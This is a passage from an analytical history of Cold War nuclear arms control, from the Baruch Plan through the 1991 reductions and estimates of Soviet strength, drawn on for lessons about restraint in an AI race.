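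Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. Under his *Draft international convention to prohibit the production and employment of weapons* (1946), governments would ban the bomb first. The Australian delegation at the United Nations reported that signatories would have three months to destroy their stocks. Governments would also have six months to pass laws against violations, according to the press report *Russian Views on Atomic Energy*.

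| | Baruch | Gromyko |
|---|---|---|
| First step | All states accept international control | All states ban the bomb |
| American bombs | The United States keeps them until the controls work | The United States destroys them within three months |
| Inspection | Starts before American disarmament | No inspection system at the time of the ban |
| Punishment | No great-power veto | National laws, with the Security Council veto intact |

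The order mattered to Moscow because it couldn't take back what foreign inspectors learned early on about Soviet uranium deposits and factories. If the process then broke down, the United States would still have its bombs and would know much more about where to aim them. Baruch set no date for American disarmament and made it subject to his country's "constitutional processes". Washington could go on making bombs in the meantime. According to figures the US government later declassified, it had nine bombs in 1946 and 50 in 1948.

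The Americans had the same complaint about the Soviet proposal, since only they had bombs to destroy, and they would have had to destroy them in return for a Soviet promise that nobody could check. Smith (1946), in *The Ambassador in the Soviet Union (Smith) to the Secretary of State*, called Gromyko's offer "thoroughly disingenuous" and said that inspection was the basic issue. Gromyko's answer, in the press report *Atomic Energy Control*, was that Americans exaggerated the importance of inspection and that only cooperation could guarantee control. This was a weak answer from one of the world's most secretive governments. But the United States would still have known how to make bombs after destroying its own, while Baruch's sequence would have required the Soviet Union to give up its programme before it had learned how.

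Baruch's plan was reciprocal in that every country would end up without national bombs, but its timing was closer to the lead condition, because the United States would stay ahead until the Soviet Union could no longer catch up. The UN commission approved the plan's essentials by ten votes to none in December 1946, but the Soviet Union abstained and the talks produced no agreement.

### Would Stalin have accepted any offer?

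Stalin put his security chief, Lavrentiy Beria, in charge of an all-out bomb programme on 20 August 1945, three weeks before Stimson wrote his memorandum. In *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), the historian David Holloway concludes that Stalin would have wanted his own bomb even if the Americans had told him about theirs during the war. Documents in the University of Maryland Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* show that Stalin and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, followed the UN talks carefully but did not necessarily believe an agreement was possible or desirable.

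If this is right, neither order of steps would have worked, because a follower can refuse to stop until it has caught up. Stimson's hope that trusting the Soviets would make them trustworthy then looks naive, and Baruch lost little by insisting on controls first. But he gained nothing by it either, and since the United States had a four-year lead, trying Stimson's approach and failing would probably have done little harm. Stalin wanted a bomb, but he might still have accepted limits once he had a few. We can't tell from the documents how he would have responded to a direct offer, because Washington never made one.

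### Forgoing the hydrogen bomb

The Soviet test of August 1949 ended the American monopoly. Some officials and physicists responded by asking for a crash programme to build a hydrogen bomb, in which an ordinary atomic bomb ignites a much larger fusion explosion. Lewis Strauss, a member of the Atomic Energy Commission, called a massive effort "the way to stay ahead". McGeorge Bundy, a former national security adviser to Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, quotes him in a 1982 essay in The New York Review of Books.

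Oppenheimer chaired the commission's scientific advisers, the General Advisory Committee (1949), who reported on 30 October. They thought a concerted effort had a better than even chance of producing a hydrogen bomb within five years. Such a bomb might be hundreds of times as powerful as existing ones, and adding more fuel could increase its power without limit. All eight members present opposed an all-out effort to build one, but they disagreed about what the United States should promise.

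Six of them wanted an unqualified commitment not to build the weapon. They argued that if the Soviets built one and used it, America could retaliate about as effectively with its "large stock of atomic bombs" as with the new weapon. They also thought an American programme wouldn't deter a Soviet one, and hoped American restraint would set an example.

The other two, the physicists Enrico Fermi and I. I. Rabi, wanted the United States to invite other countries to join a pledge not to build hydrogen bombs. They also relied on the atomic stockpile, but as insurance against cheating. They thought it highly probable that existing instruments could detect another country's test, even without an inspection system. According to a review of Bundy's book in The New York Review of Books, Rabi would have developed the bomb if the attempt at an agreement failed.

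Fermi and Rabi's proposal follows the reciprocal condition, and a lead in atomic bombs made the offer safer. The majority's proposal fits neither condition exactly. It depended on American strength, but the promise would have held even if the Soviets had built a hydrogen bomb first. The United States needed only enough atomic bombs to retaliate, which both sides could have at the same time, while only one side can have a secure lead.

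The committee proposed only limited restraint. The same report recommended studying ways to produce more bomb material and called for more work on tactical atomic weapons. By 1949 the United States had about 170 atomic bombs and the Soviet Union had tested one. Soviet leaders might have seen the Americans as giving up a weapon they couldn't yet build while enlarging an arsenal that nobody else could match.

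### Truman's decision

The Joint Chiefs of Staff thought that it would be intolerable for the Soviet Union alone to have the hydrogen bomb, and that American restraint wouldn't prevent this. Acheson, by now secretary of state, asked Oppenheimer and Conant why the Soviets would follow an American example. In Bundy's view, neither man ever gave a solid reason. On 31 January 1950 Truman met Acheson, Lilienthal and the secretary of defense for seven minutes. He asked whether the Russians could build the bomb. When they agreed that the Russians could, he said, "we have no choice". He announced the decision to go ahead that day, and in March he ordered an all-out effort.

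Truman's question left little room for restraint of any kind, because it was about what the Soviet Union could do. The Soviets could not have satisfied him by choosing not to build a weapon they were able to build. Slowing when the rival slowed would have required him to also ask whether the Soviets might agree to stop and whether Americans would know if they cheated.

Bundy thinks Truman made the right choice between the options he was given, but that his advisers left out the best one, a ban on large thermonuclear tests that could have grown out of Fermi and Rabi's pledge. Neither side could be sure its design worked without a test, and each could detect the other's tests from outside the other's borders. A ban would therefore have avoided the quarrel over inspectors that divided Baruch and Gromyko, and laboratory research could have continued. There is no record that anyone asked Fermi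 or Rabi to develop the idea. Bundy doesn't claim that Stalin would have agreed to a ban.

Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet hydrogen bomb, was more pessimistic. He wrote in his *Memoirs* (1990) that Soviet leaders would have seen American restraint as a trick or a sign of weakness, and would have pressed on either way. His testimony is strong evidence against the majority's hope that American restraint would set an example. It is weaker evidence against a test ban, since the United States could have gone ahead with its own bomb if the Soviets refused or broke the agreement.

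### The last months before the first test

In 1952 the State Department set up a panel on disarmament with Oppenheimer as chairman and Bundy as secretary. According to the department's *Memorandum for the Files* (1952), the members decided at a private meeting on 6 May to ask whether serious work on disarmament could help American security at all, and Oppenheimer thought the answer might be no. But later that month they agreed to propose postponing the first thermonuclear test.

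Bush, who was also on the panel, thought the test would remove the last chance of stopping these weapons. He took his case to Acheson, who wouldn't try to change the plan. According to Bundy, nobody asked Truman to delay the test for this purpose. Truman disliked a separate suggestion to wait until after the presidential election, because he thought it would let politics affect national security. The test went ahead on 1 November, three days before the vote. Officials expected to need another 18 months to turn a successful experiment into weapons, so a delay of a few months would have used only a small part of the time available.

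How far ahead the Americans were depends on which Soviet test one counts.

| Milestone | United States | Soviet Union | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| First atomic bomb test | 16 July 1945 | 29 August 1949 | 4 years |
| First Soviet bomb with thermonuclear fuel, compared with the American test of 1952 | 1 November 1952 (10.4 megatons) | 12 August 1953 (0.4 megatons) | 9 months |
| First two-stage hydrogen bomb | 1 November 1952 (10.4 megatons) | 22 November 1955 (1.6 megatons) | 3 years |

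The Soviet device of 1953 was far less powerful than the American one, and its design was hard to scale up. But a bomber could carry it, while the American device weighed roughly 80 tons.

Strauss believed that if the Americans had waited for the Soviets to go first, they might never have had time to catch up. Herbert York, a physicist who had directed the Livermore weapons laboratory, disagreed. He argued in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* that the advisers had been basically right to oppose the programme. His book *The Advisors*, which Bundy found technically persuasive, concludes that even if the United States had done nothing until the first Soviet thermonuclear test, it would have had plenty of time to respond.

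The dates partly support York. American scientists needed about 20 months to get from the design breakthrough in early 1951 to the test of November 1952. The Soviets took 27 months to get from their 1953 device to a two-stage bomb. An American programme that began in August 1953 could therefore have finished first, if its scientists had made the breakthrough as quickly. But Truman couldn't have known these dates in 1950, and as Bundy points out, any president who had chosen restraint would have suffered severe political damage when the Soviets announced a success, even if the United States still had time to build a two-stage bomb first.

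### Strength before talks

When Acheson drafted the recommendation to build the hydrogen bomb, he added a call for a review of military and diplomatic policy as a concession to Lilienthal, who had hoped to use such a review to block immediate action. The review became NSC-68, an April 1950 paper that called for a rapid build-up of Western strength. Paul Nitze, head of policy planning at the State Department, was its main drafter.

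In speeches that February, Acheson said the West had to create "situations of strength" because the Soviet Union exploited weakness wherever it found it and would keep only agreements that matched existing conditions. NSC-68 likewise treated negotiation as a way to win support for the build-up and record its results. It rejected both negotiation as a separate course of action and preventive war. After North Korea invaded the South in June 1950, Truman adopted the programme, and American military spending more than tripled by 1953.

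This policy of negotiating from strength was a weaker commitment than the lead condition. Acheson said only that the United States could bargain more successfully once it was stronger. He didn't say that it would slow down at some level of superiority, so Soviet leaders had no threshold to watch for or promise to test.

Coral Bell, an Australian scholar of international relations, examined the policy in *Negotiation from Strength* (1962). According to Kirkus Reviews, she thought the phrase "negotiation from strength" appealed to Americans because it combined two theories of diplomacy. Bell objected that the moment of sufficient strength keeps receding. The rival builds too, so a state that was almost ready to talk finds that it needs more strength. If it does pull clearly ahead, it sees less need to bargain because it has less to gain from concessions. The leader in Stafford and Trager's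 model behaves the same way.

The record up to 1953 fits Bell's objection fairly well. While the United States had a nuclear monopoly, it wouldn't disarm until controls were working. After losing the monopoly, it wanted the hydrogen bomb before serious talks, and when that bomb was almost ready, it wouldn't postpone the test. Only scientific advisers told Truman that the country already had enough, and he overruled them. Acheson may not have expected talks to succeed however strong the United States was. The Spectator's *Against Kennan* (1958), a review of Acheson's later lectures, said he believed that no nuclear or other agreement with Russia was possible.

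There were good reasons to rearm Western Europe, but they don't show that the United States had to test a hydrogen bomb before asking whether Moscow would forgo one. Acheson's defenders can argue that his policy of building strength first was mainly meant to prevent a Soviet advance in Europe, and that it did. By 1950 Communists had taken power in Czechoslovakia, the Soviets had blockaded West Berlin, and American conventional forces in Europe were weak. An offer of restraint might have frightened the allies without reassuring Stalin. The lack of a treaty by 1953 doesn't prove the policy failed, because it needed time to work and the two countries did sign arms treaties later.

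### How far two cases with one leader can go

The atomic and hydrogen bombs aren't independent cases. The United States led and the Soviet Union followed both times, Stalin made the Soviet decisions, and Acheson, Lilienthal, Oppenheimer and Bush took part in both American debates. If Stalin was unusually suspicious, or if the early Cold War was an unusually bad time for agreements, that would have affected both outcomes.

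The United States had a complete nuclear monopoly for four years and kept making bombs throughout, which refutes the claim that a long lead always makes its holder stop. But two cases can't show how often a leader would do the same, and neither tests the lead condition properly, because no president ever told Moscow how large a lead would be enough. They also can't show that the reciprocal condition would have worked, because Baruch's version put American disarmament last and Fermi and Rabi's never reached Moscow.

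The Soviet Union didn't attack when a hostile United States gained an unprecedented weapon. It built its own bomb with the help of spies, including Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the American project. This is some evidence that a country behind in AI would try theft and imitation before war. But Stalin had no practical way to destroy American bomb factories, whereas China could reach American data centres with missiles or cyberattacks.

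Violations are also harder to detect with AI. Fermi and Rabi could propose a pledge without inspectors because a country needed a huge explosion to find out whether its hydrogen bomb worked. A company can train and test an AI model inside a data centre without such a detectable signal, so a similar pledge on AI would reopen the argument over inspection that Baruch and Gromyko never resolved.

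## What arms control from strength produced, 1964–1991

After Stalin died in 1953, Soviet leaders slowly became more willing to bargain over nuclear weapons. In August 1963 they joined the United States and Britain in banning nuclear tests everywhere except underground. The three governments left out underground tests because they couldn't agree on inspectors, the issue that had divided Baruch and Gromyko in 1946. Over the next 28 years, American presidents considered restraint from several positions of strength.

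| Case | Who led | Condition attached to American restraint | What the Soviet Union did | Limits that resulted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze on missiles and bombers, 1964 | United States, by a wide margin | Reciprocal, with inspections | Refused and kept building | None until 1972 |
| Multiple warheads, 1968–1974 | United States, by about five years | Reciprocal, on terms that favoured the leader | Made a counter-offer that favoured the follower, then built its own | None in SALT I |
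| Missile defence, 1972 | United States in technology, though only Moscow had a working system | Reciprocal | Agreed | Two sites each |
| Biological weapons, 1969 | Neither clearly | None | Signed a ban and secretly broke it | A treaty without inspections |
| Missiles in Europe, 1979–1987 | Soviet Union at first | Reciprocal, with a deadline | Walked out, then returned and agreed | 2,692 missiles destroyed |
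| Reykjavik summit, 1986 | United States, in missile-defence research | Deep cuts by both, with the research left free | Refused | None at the summit |
| Short-range weapons and alert levels, 1991 | United States | None for most steps | Matched them within eight days | Large cuts without a treaty |

As in Truman's time, no president told Moscow how large a lead would be enough, although several of the offers would have preserved an American lead.

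### The freeze that would have kept America ahead

In January 1964 President Lyndon Johnson's *Statement by the President on the Reopening of the Geneva Disarmament Conference* suggested that both sides explore freezing the numbers and kinds of their long-range bombers and missiles. The offer was reciprocal, but a freeze would have left the United States far ahead. American intelligence estimated that the Soviet Union had only 205 to 235 intercontinental missile launchers in mid-1964, according to the Office of the Historian's *National Intelligence Estimate*. In June 1966 American officials counted 1,480 land- and sea-based missiles on their own side and close to 400 on the Soviet side, according to the N.Z. Press Association's *Superiority of U.S. Missiles*.

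Washington had some warning that Moscow would object to the freeze. In the Office of the Historian's *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–4–63* (1963), written ten months before the offer, analysts thought Soviet leaders were "far from willing to accept a position of strategic inferiority". Soviet negotiators did object, and in August 1964 they complained that the freeze involved too much inspection. In a once-confidential history of its work under Johnson, the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency concluded that the Soviet Union would not accept measures that preserved American nuclear superiority.

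Inspections may have mattered as much as the gap. That March, Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador in Washington, summed up his country's traditional policy as "no inspection without actual disarmament", according to the Office of the Historian's *Arms Control and Disarmament*. A freeze would have opened Soviet territory to foreign inspectors while leaving every American missile in place. One Soviet negotiator hinted in private that some agreement might be possible without inspections, but he made no counter-offer. American officials couldn't agree on how far to rely on their own intelligence instead of inspectors.

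Americans reasoned similarly when a limit threatened an advantage they held. The Soviet Union proposed that each side keep a small missile force, perhaps fewer than 100, until the end of a general disarmament. The United States refused, partly because accepting would have meant giving up its superiority. The Joint Chiefs of Staff opposed a ban on large underground tests because the Soviets were ahead in large weapons and could use small tests to catch up elsewhere. They also warned that halting production of bomb material might no longer benefit the United States once the Soviet stockpile grew. By that reasoning, the leading side should want limits only while it is well ahead, which is also when its rival is least likely to accept them.

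Smaller reciprocal steps were a little more successful. In April 1964 Johnson and the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev announced parallel cuts in the production of bomb material, without inspectors. But the American agency doubted that the Soviets had kept their promise to stop building two large reactors.

The Soviet missile force kept growing. By 1968 the Soviet Union had 858 intercontinental missiles to America's 1,054, according to American Foreign Relations' *Nuclear Strategy and Diplomacy*.

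### Multiple warheads

A multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicle, or MIRV, lets one missile carry several warheads and send each to a different target. This can give an advantage to the side that fires first. Suppose an attacker needs two warheads to destroy one enemy missile in its silo. If each of its missiles carries one warhead, the attacker must use 600 missiles to destroy 300. If each carries three, it needs only 200.

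The United States began testing MIRVs in 1968, and the Soviet Union had tested none when the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) opened in November 1969. Gerard Smith, who ran the American arms control agency and led the delegation, wanted to ban MIRVs. *Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels* (Kieninger, 2016) recounts his warning that if negotiators left a weapon out of an agreement, the arms race would move to that weapon.

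In 1970 each government made a proposal it could be fairly sure the other would refuse. The Americans wanted to ban testing and deploying the warheads, with on-site inspections, but not producing them. The United States could then have kept what it had learned from its tests and stockpiled warheads, while Soviet engineers couldn't have tested at all. The Soviets wanted to ban production and deployment but not testing, and they would not accept inspectors. They could then have tested until they caught up, and nobody outside could have checked what their factories were making. *Special SALT BriefNotes*, written for American officials in May 1972, blames Soviet terms for the failure to agree.

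Other participants blamed Washington. A member of the American delegation told the broadcaster WGBH that the delegation had asked permission to add a ban on production, which would have removed the most obvious unfairness, and that Washington had refused. Senior Soviet officials later told him they believed Moscow would have accepted a test ban, even with the Americans ahead. Dobrynin, quoted in Arms Control Wonk (2009), thought the White House demanded on-site inspections because it knew Moscow would reject them. He also remembered Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, teasing him about wanting to ban something that only the Americans had.

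A ban on flight tests probably didn't require inspectors. The arms control analyst Michael Krepon points out in *Retrospectives on MIRVing in the First Nuclear Age* (Arms Control Wonk, 2016) that the agency's own advisory committee thought each side could monitor such a ban from a distance. He thinks Nixon's team mainly wanted freedom of action.

The case for keeping that freedom was serious. Soviet factories were turning out 200 to 300 new missiles a year, and MIRVs were the only new strategic missile programme the United States had under way. Melvin Laird, the defense secretary, later argued that MIRVs were the only feasible answer because Congress would not pay for more missiles. William Hyland, a close aide to Kissinger, thought that refusing to ban MIRVs had damaged American security. But he doubted that Nixon could have made the Pentagon accept both a ban and sharp limits on missile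 defence, and then persuaded the Soviets to agree.

SALT I, which Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed in May 1972, froze missile launchers for five years and left MIRVs unlimited. A briefing to NATO (1973) gave the ceilings on intercontinental missiles as 1,618 for the Soviet Union and 1,054 for the United States. The Soviets had refused a freeze when they were behind, but accepted this one, which left them ahead in launchers. Nixon could accept fewer launchers because American missiles would carry more warheads. Kieninger cites a letter in which Kissinger's deputy told Ronald Reagan, then governor of California, that America's 1,710 missiles would carry about 5,900 warheads, compared with 3,700 for the Soviet Union.

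Many Americans disliked being behind on paper as much as the Soviets had. In a resolution that year, Congress asked that any future treaty give the United States intercontinental forces no smaller than the Soviet Union's. Soviet leaders were probably no less proud in 1964.

Kissinger assured senators that the American lead in warheads would last for the period of the agreement. The Soviet Union tested MIRVs in 1973 and began deploying them the next year. Within about six years of the first American MIRV test, the lead had turned into a weakness. Soviet missiles were bigger, so they could carry more and heavier warheads. According to *Richardson, Schlesinger, and Rumsfeld*, the OSD Historical Office's history of the Pentagon in those years, a couple of hundred accurate Soviet missiles with MIRVs could have wiped out America's most accurate land-based missiles.

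In 1974 Kissinger told reporters, "I wish I had thought through the implications of a MIRVed world more thoughtfully". Krepon doubts this was candid, because everyone involved in the decision knew what would follow. The best Kissinger could get that year was a tentative limit of 1,320 land- and sea-based missiles with multiple warheads on each side.

A ban on MIRVs also became harder to verify the longer the American lead lasted. Before anyone had tested a MIRV, each side could have verified a ban by watching for flight tests. After 1968, a ban on flight tests would still have stopped the Soviets from developing MIRVs but not the Americans, and after 1973 it would have stopped neither. If a dangerous technology is visible only during testing, a leader that waits for a more secure lead may lose the easiest way to enforce restraint.

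### Trading missile defence

Missile defence offers better support for bargaining from strength. In the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum From the Joint Chiefs of Staff to Secretary of Defense McNamara*, the Chiefs had argued that announcing a decision to build missile defences would put pressure on Moscow to seek an agreement. Nixon got funds for a system through the Senate by a single vote in 1969. In 1972 the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty limited each country to two sites.

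The Soviets had their own reason to want a treaty limiting missile defences. In December 1970 they proposed limiting defences first and leaving offensive weapons for later. *Nixon and Arms Control* explains that this would have let them keep modernising their missiles. Each side gave up an expensive system of doubtful value and kept the programme it cared about more. American planners had wanted MIRVs partly to overwhelm Soviet defences. The treaty therefore removed one of the main arguments for MIRVs, but the United States kept deploying them.

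### Renouncing biological weapons

On 25 November 1969 Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons whatever other countries did. He extended the pledge to toxins the following February. The United States kept only defensive research, and within three years it had destroyed its whole stockpile, according to Issues in Science and Technology's *Biological warfare*.

It isn't clear that America led in biological weapons. *President Nixon's Decision to Renounce the U.S. Offensive Biological Weapons Program* (Tucker and Mahan, 2009) describes both the United States and the Soviet Union as having advanced capabilities by the late 1960s. Nixon could give up these weapons because he had nuclear weapons to deter an attack, and because germs are a cheap weapon that would mostly help poorer countries. Like the scientists who opposed the hydrogen bomb in 1949, he was relying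 on having enough other weapons.

The Soviet Union signed a treaty in 1972 that banned the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons but had no provision for routine inspections. Soviet officials then expanded their programme in secret, largely through a network of supposedly civilian laboratories called Biopreparat. An anthrax leak from a military site in Sverdlovsk killed at least 66 people in 1979, and the Soviet government blamed bad meat. Boris Yeltsin admitted the truth in 1992. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, wrote in his memoir *Biohazard* (1999) that he and his colleagues hadn't believed Nixon and had assumed the Americans were hiding their programme too.

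This is evidence against the hope that a rival will copy restraint, and against relying on reciprocity without inspectors, since on paper the Soviet Union had done exactly what the Americans asked. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026) goes further, arguing that Washington tends to overlook cheating to protect its agreements with hostile states, and goes on complying long after they have stopped. But the United States lost little by Nixon's decision. He gave up weapons that his advisers thought it didn't need, and keeping them would hardly have made the Soviets close their laboratories.

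### Missiles in Europe

In the late 1970s the Soviet Union began deploying the SS-20, a mobile missile with three warheads that could reach any capital in Western Europe. NATO had no comparable missiles on land. In December 1979 its members decided to install 572 American missiles starting in 1983, 108 of them Pershing II ballistic missiles and the rest cruise missiles. They offered to negotiate with the Soviet Union in the meantime.

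In November 1981 Reagan turned this into an offer to cancel the American missiles if the Soviet Union scrapped the SS-20 and its older equivalents. Soviet leaders thought it a bad bargain to destroy weapons they had in exchange for the cancellation of weapons the Americans had yet to deploy. Americans had made much the same objection to Gromyko's plan to ban the bomb in 1946. The next summer the two chief negotiators, walking in the woods near Geneva, sketched a compromise that would have left each side with 75 launchers in Europe and kept the Pershing II out. Both governments rejected it.

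The first American missiles arrived in November 1983, and the Soviet delegation walked out of the talks on 23 November. The Soviet Union agreed to return in January 1985. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of December 1987, the two countries eliminated all their land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. By June 1991 they had destroyed 2,692 missiles, 1,846 Soviet and 846 American.

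NATO's decision clearly answered a Soviet advantage if one counts only this class of missile. But an SS-20 couldn't reach the United States, while a Pershing II in West Germany could hit Soviet territory within minutes, so Soviet planners saw it as an addition to America's long-range arsenal. They also pointed to the British and French nuclear forces, which NATO left out of the count. Some of this was propaganda, but Soviet fear of a surprise attack seems to have been real. When NATO rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer in November 1983, Soviet commanders put some nuclear-capable aircraft in East Germany on higher alert. Historians disagree about how dangerous this was.

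INF is therefore a poor example of waiting for a lead. NATO threatened to deploy missiles on a set date and offered to drop the threat in exchange for equal restraint. The deployments gave the Soviets something to negotiate away, and the two sides agreed on a limit of zero, which left neither behind.

### Reykjavik

When Reagan met Mikhail Gorbachev at Reykjavik in October 1986, the American advantage was mostly in the future. Reagan had launched the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) in 1983 to develop a shield against ballistic missiles. No such shield existed, but the United States led in much of the technology it would need. Gorbachev offered to halve long-range arsenals and remove intermediate-range missiles from Europe. By the last session they were discussing abolishing all nuclear weapons.

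Gorbachev insisted that SDI research stay in the laboratory for ten years, and Reagan refused. A country with a working shield could attack without fearing much retaliation, so Soviet leaders could see even a purely defensive system as preparation for a first strike. Reagan promised to share the technology. Gorbachev answered that he could hardly take the promise seriously when the Americans wouldn't even share equipment for drilling oil or running dairies. His objection was fair, and Reagan also had no way to bind his successors to the promise.

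At Reykjavik the United States, which held the lead, gave up a chance of very deep cuts to protect an advantage it never obtained. Reagan's defenders reply that Gorbachev came to Reykjavik at all because SDI worried him. They also point out that he later dropped his objection, agreeing in February 1987 to an INF treaty without any limit on SDI. By then Soviet scientists had been telling him that decoys or extra missiles could defeat a shield cheaply, so he may have dropped the demand because he feared SDI less.

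### The reductions of 1991

President George H. W. Bush came closest to the restraint that supporters of a secure lead hope for. On 27 September 1991 he announced that the United States would withdraw its short-range nuclear weapons from land bases overseas and from its surface ships and attack submarines. Moscow learned of the plan only hours before the public. Koch (2018), in *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives of 1991-1992*, calls the measures "unilateral-reciprocal", because Bush would act alone but challenged Moscow to take comparable steps. Only his proposals for talks and a further treaty depended on a Soviet answer.

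By the end of the next day, for the first time in over 30 years, no American bomber was on alert (Koch 2012). Gorbachev responded on 5 October with similar cuts to short-range weapons, and also took Soviet bombers off alert. When the United States announced a second round the following January, Yeltsin answered within a day. The American stockpile halved between 1990 and 1994, faster than at any other time.

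Bush made the first cuts and asked for a matching step, much as Osgood had recommended, but his cuts were far larger than Osgood's cautious opening moves. He could start with large cuts because the Soviet Union was no longer much of a rival. Its alliance in Eastern Europe had dissolved, hardliners had attempted a coup in August, and by December the country had broken up. Bush also worried about who would control thousands of small warheads scattered across the breakaway republics, and Gorbachev wanted them back in Russia just as badly. This shared fear and the lack of a real contest favoured reciprocal cuts, but China today is in a very different position from the Soviet Union that autumn.

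Without a treaty, there were no inspections either. Russia still has well over a thousand short-range nuclear warheads by most outside estimates, several times as many as the United States has.

In the same speech, Bush proposed a ban on land-based missiles with multiple warheads, a step he couldn't take alone. The two countries agreed to it in START II in 1993, but that treaty never took effect. The agreement came more than 20 years after the United States missed a chance at a similar ban in 1970.

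### Did American strength or Soviet change end the race?

Those who credit strength can point to the terms of the INF Treaty, which were close to what Reagan had demanded in 1981 and Moscow had then rejected. They can also point out that Soviet leaders agreed to resume talks in January 1985, two months before Gorbachev took office. By then the American missiles were already arriving, and the Soviet walk-out had failed to stop them. The political scientists Stephen Brooks and William Wohlforth went further in 2000, arguing that economic decline left the Soviet Union little choice but to retreat.

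However, the same pressure had led Gorbachev's predecessors to walk out of talks and later resume them, but not to accept Reagan's terms. Gorbachev stopped Soviet nuclear tests for 18 months from August 1985 although the United States kept testing, and in December 1988 he promised to cut his armed forces by half a million without asking for anything in return. A leader responding only to being outmatched could have made fewer concessions and made them more slowly. Robert English, answering Brooks and Wohlforth in 2002, argued that Soviet decline didn't dictate Gorbachev's response, which owed a lot to Soviet experts' new ideas about security.

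Both explanations are probably partly true. NATO's missiles gave Gorbachev a reason to agree to eliminate intermediate-range missiles, and gave the Americans something to trade in return. But the biggest concessions came only after he had decided that the West wasn't about to attack. American strength didn't produce that belief by itself, and in 1983 it seems to have made Soviet leaders more afraid of an attack.

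Most of these concessions also came from the side that was falling behind, so they give little support to the lead condition, which relies on the leader to stop. American military spending levelled off in the later 1980s mainly because of budget deficits and a more reluctant Congress, and neither Reagan nor Bush announced that the country had built enough.

### Limits that preserve an advantage

The historian John Maurer has a simpler explanation for much of this record. In *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018), he distinguishes three reasons to negotiate: to disarm, to make war less likely by stabilising the balance, and to gain an advantage. He thinks American governments usually pursued several at once. In *The Forgotten Side of Arms Control* (2018), he writes that arms control "has never been purely cooperative". American leaders used it to build technological advantages that would offset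 Soviet strengths.

SALT I is a good example of arms control from strength. Maurer argues in his book on the talks that Nixon, Kissinger and Laird meant to channel the competition towards areas where America was ahead. Freezing launchers but not warheads would favour the country with better technology. But with MIRVs the plan worked for only a few years, so Maurer's argument is stronger as an account of what American officials wanted than as a recommendation.

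For a follower, though, the leader's motives are what matter. A Soviet official who suspected that the 1964 freeze or the 1970 test ban would lock in American superiority was right about the effect and, if Maurer is right, at least partly right about the motive. That makes a leader's later promises of restraint harder to believe, even when they are sincere. In *Arms Control Among Rivals*, Maurer (2021) expects the United States, China and Russia to keep using negotiations this way.

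Wolfsthal (2020) views the treaties more favourably in *Why Arms Control?*, arguing that legally binding and verified agreements probably stopped the race from getting worse. The two positions are compatible, because a limit can favour one side and still leave both safer, as long as the other side finds the terms acceptable enough to sign.

### Why agreements are so rare

Each government would have been better off if both had fewer weapons and it could spend the money on something else, so the number of failures needs explaining. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2020) attribute such failures to a trade-off in monitoring. A state needs to see enough of its rival's forces to know that it isn't cheating, but the same information can show where those forces are, how many there are and how to destroy them. Sometimes any inspection thorough enough to give assurance would reveal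 too much to be safe. Coe and Vaynman find this trade-off in Cold War negotiations, in arms races between the world wars and in the disputes over Iraq's weapons after 1991.

The theory closely fits the failures of 1964. Soviet negotiators rejected a halt to producing bomb material partly because it might reveal how small their stockpile was. A lead can make this problem worse, since a follower with few missiles has more to lose if the leader learns where they all are. Coe and Vaynman's trade-off is another reason to expect that a leader will have more trouble getting a verified agreement after it has pulled ahead.

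Better satellites later eased the problem by letting each side count the other's silos without sending inspectors, and SALT I depended on these satellites. The INF Treaty eased it in another way, by banning a whole class of missiles. A single banned missile was enough to prove a violation, whereas inspectors checking a freeze would have had to find and count the missiles each side still relied on. For 13 years, Americans watched the gates of a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk, and Soviet inspectors watched one in Utah.

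## How estimates of Soviet strength moved the standard for a secure lead

A state that will slow down only from a secure lead has to measure that lead. For most of the Cold War, American analysts had to estimate Soviet forces from outside, and their forecasts were often badly wrong. Garthoff's *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities* compares the declassified forecasts with later counts. Garthoff worked on some of the estimates at the CIA in the late 1950s. The table gives some of the largest errors.

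| Date of forecast | Soviet weapons | Forecast | Later count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1955–57 | Heavy bombers | 700–800 | At most 150, plus 50 tankers |
| December 1957 | Intercontinental missile launchers in mid-1961 | Up to 500 | 4 |
| February 1960 | Launchers for shorter-range missiles, from mid-1961 | 250 | 709 at their peak |
| October 1964 | Intercontinental missile launchers in mid-1970 | 400–700 | 1,371 |
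| October 1965 | Intercontinental missile launchers in mid-1975 | 500–1,000 | 1,601 |
| December 1976 (Team B) | Backfire bombers by 1984 | 500 | 235 |

### The bomber gap

In 1955 the Soviet air force showed its new Bison heavy bomber at an air display. According to the CIA's *The Riddle Inside the Enigma*, the same ten aircraft apparently flew past in different formations, so observers thought they had seen at least 20. Allowing for aircraft under repair, analysts inferred a force of up to 40 and projected rapid production. The Strategy Bridge's *National Styles, Strategic Empathy, and Cold War Nuclear Strategy* (2022) calls this mirror-imaging, because the analysts assumed that Moscow would want a large intercontinental fleet as Washington did.

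The March 1956 estimate of Soviet strength called its evidence incomplete and sometimes "fragmentary", and warned that the Soviet Union might not have the projected forces by 1959. This caution had little effect in Congress. Senator Stuart Symington, a former Air Force secretary, held hearings on American air power that year, and Congress gave the Air Force about $900 million more than President Eisenhower had requested. The United States eventually built 744 B-52 bombers, although it would have built many of them anyway.

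The U-2 spy plane first flew over the Soviet Union in the summer of 1956. CIA's *The End of the Bomber Gap* says the plane's photographs disproved the Air Force's claim that the Soviets already had almost 100 Bison bombers. But the forecasts fell slowly. In November 1957 analysts still expected the Soviets to have 250 to 450 heavy bombers and tankers in 1959. Thirteen months later they expected 100 to 150, as the president's son noted in *Memorandum From John Eisenhower to Goodpaster*.

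### The missile gap

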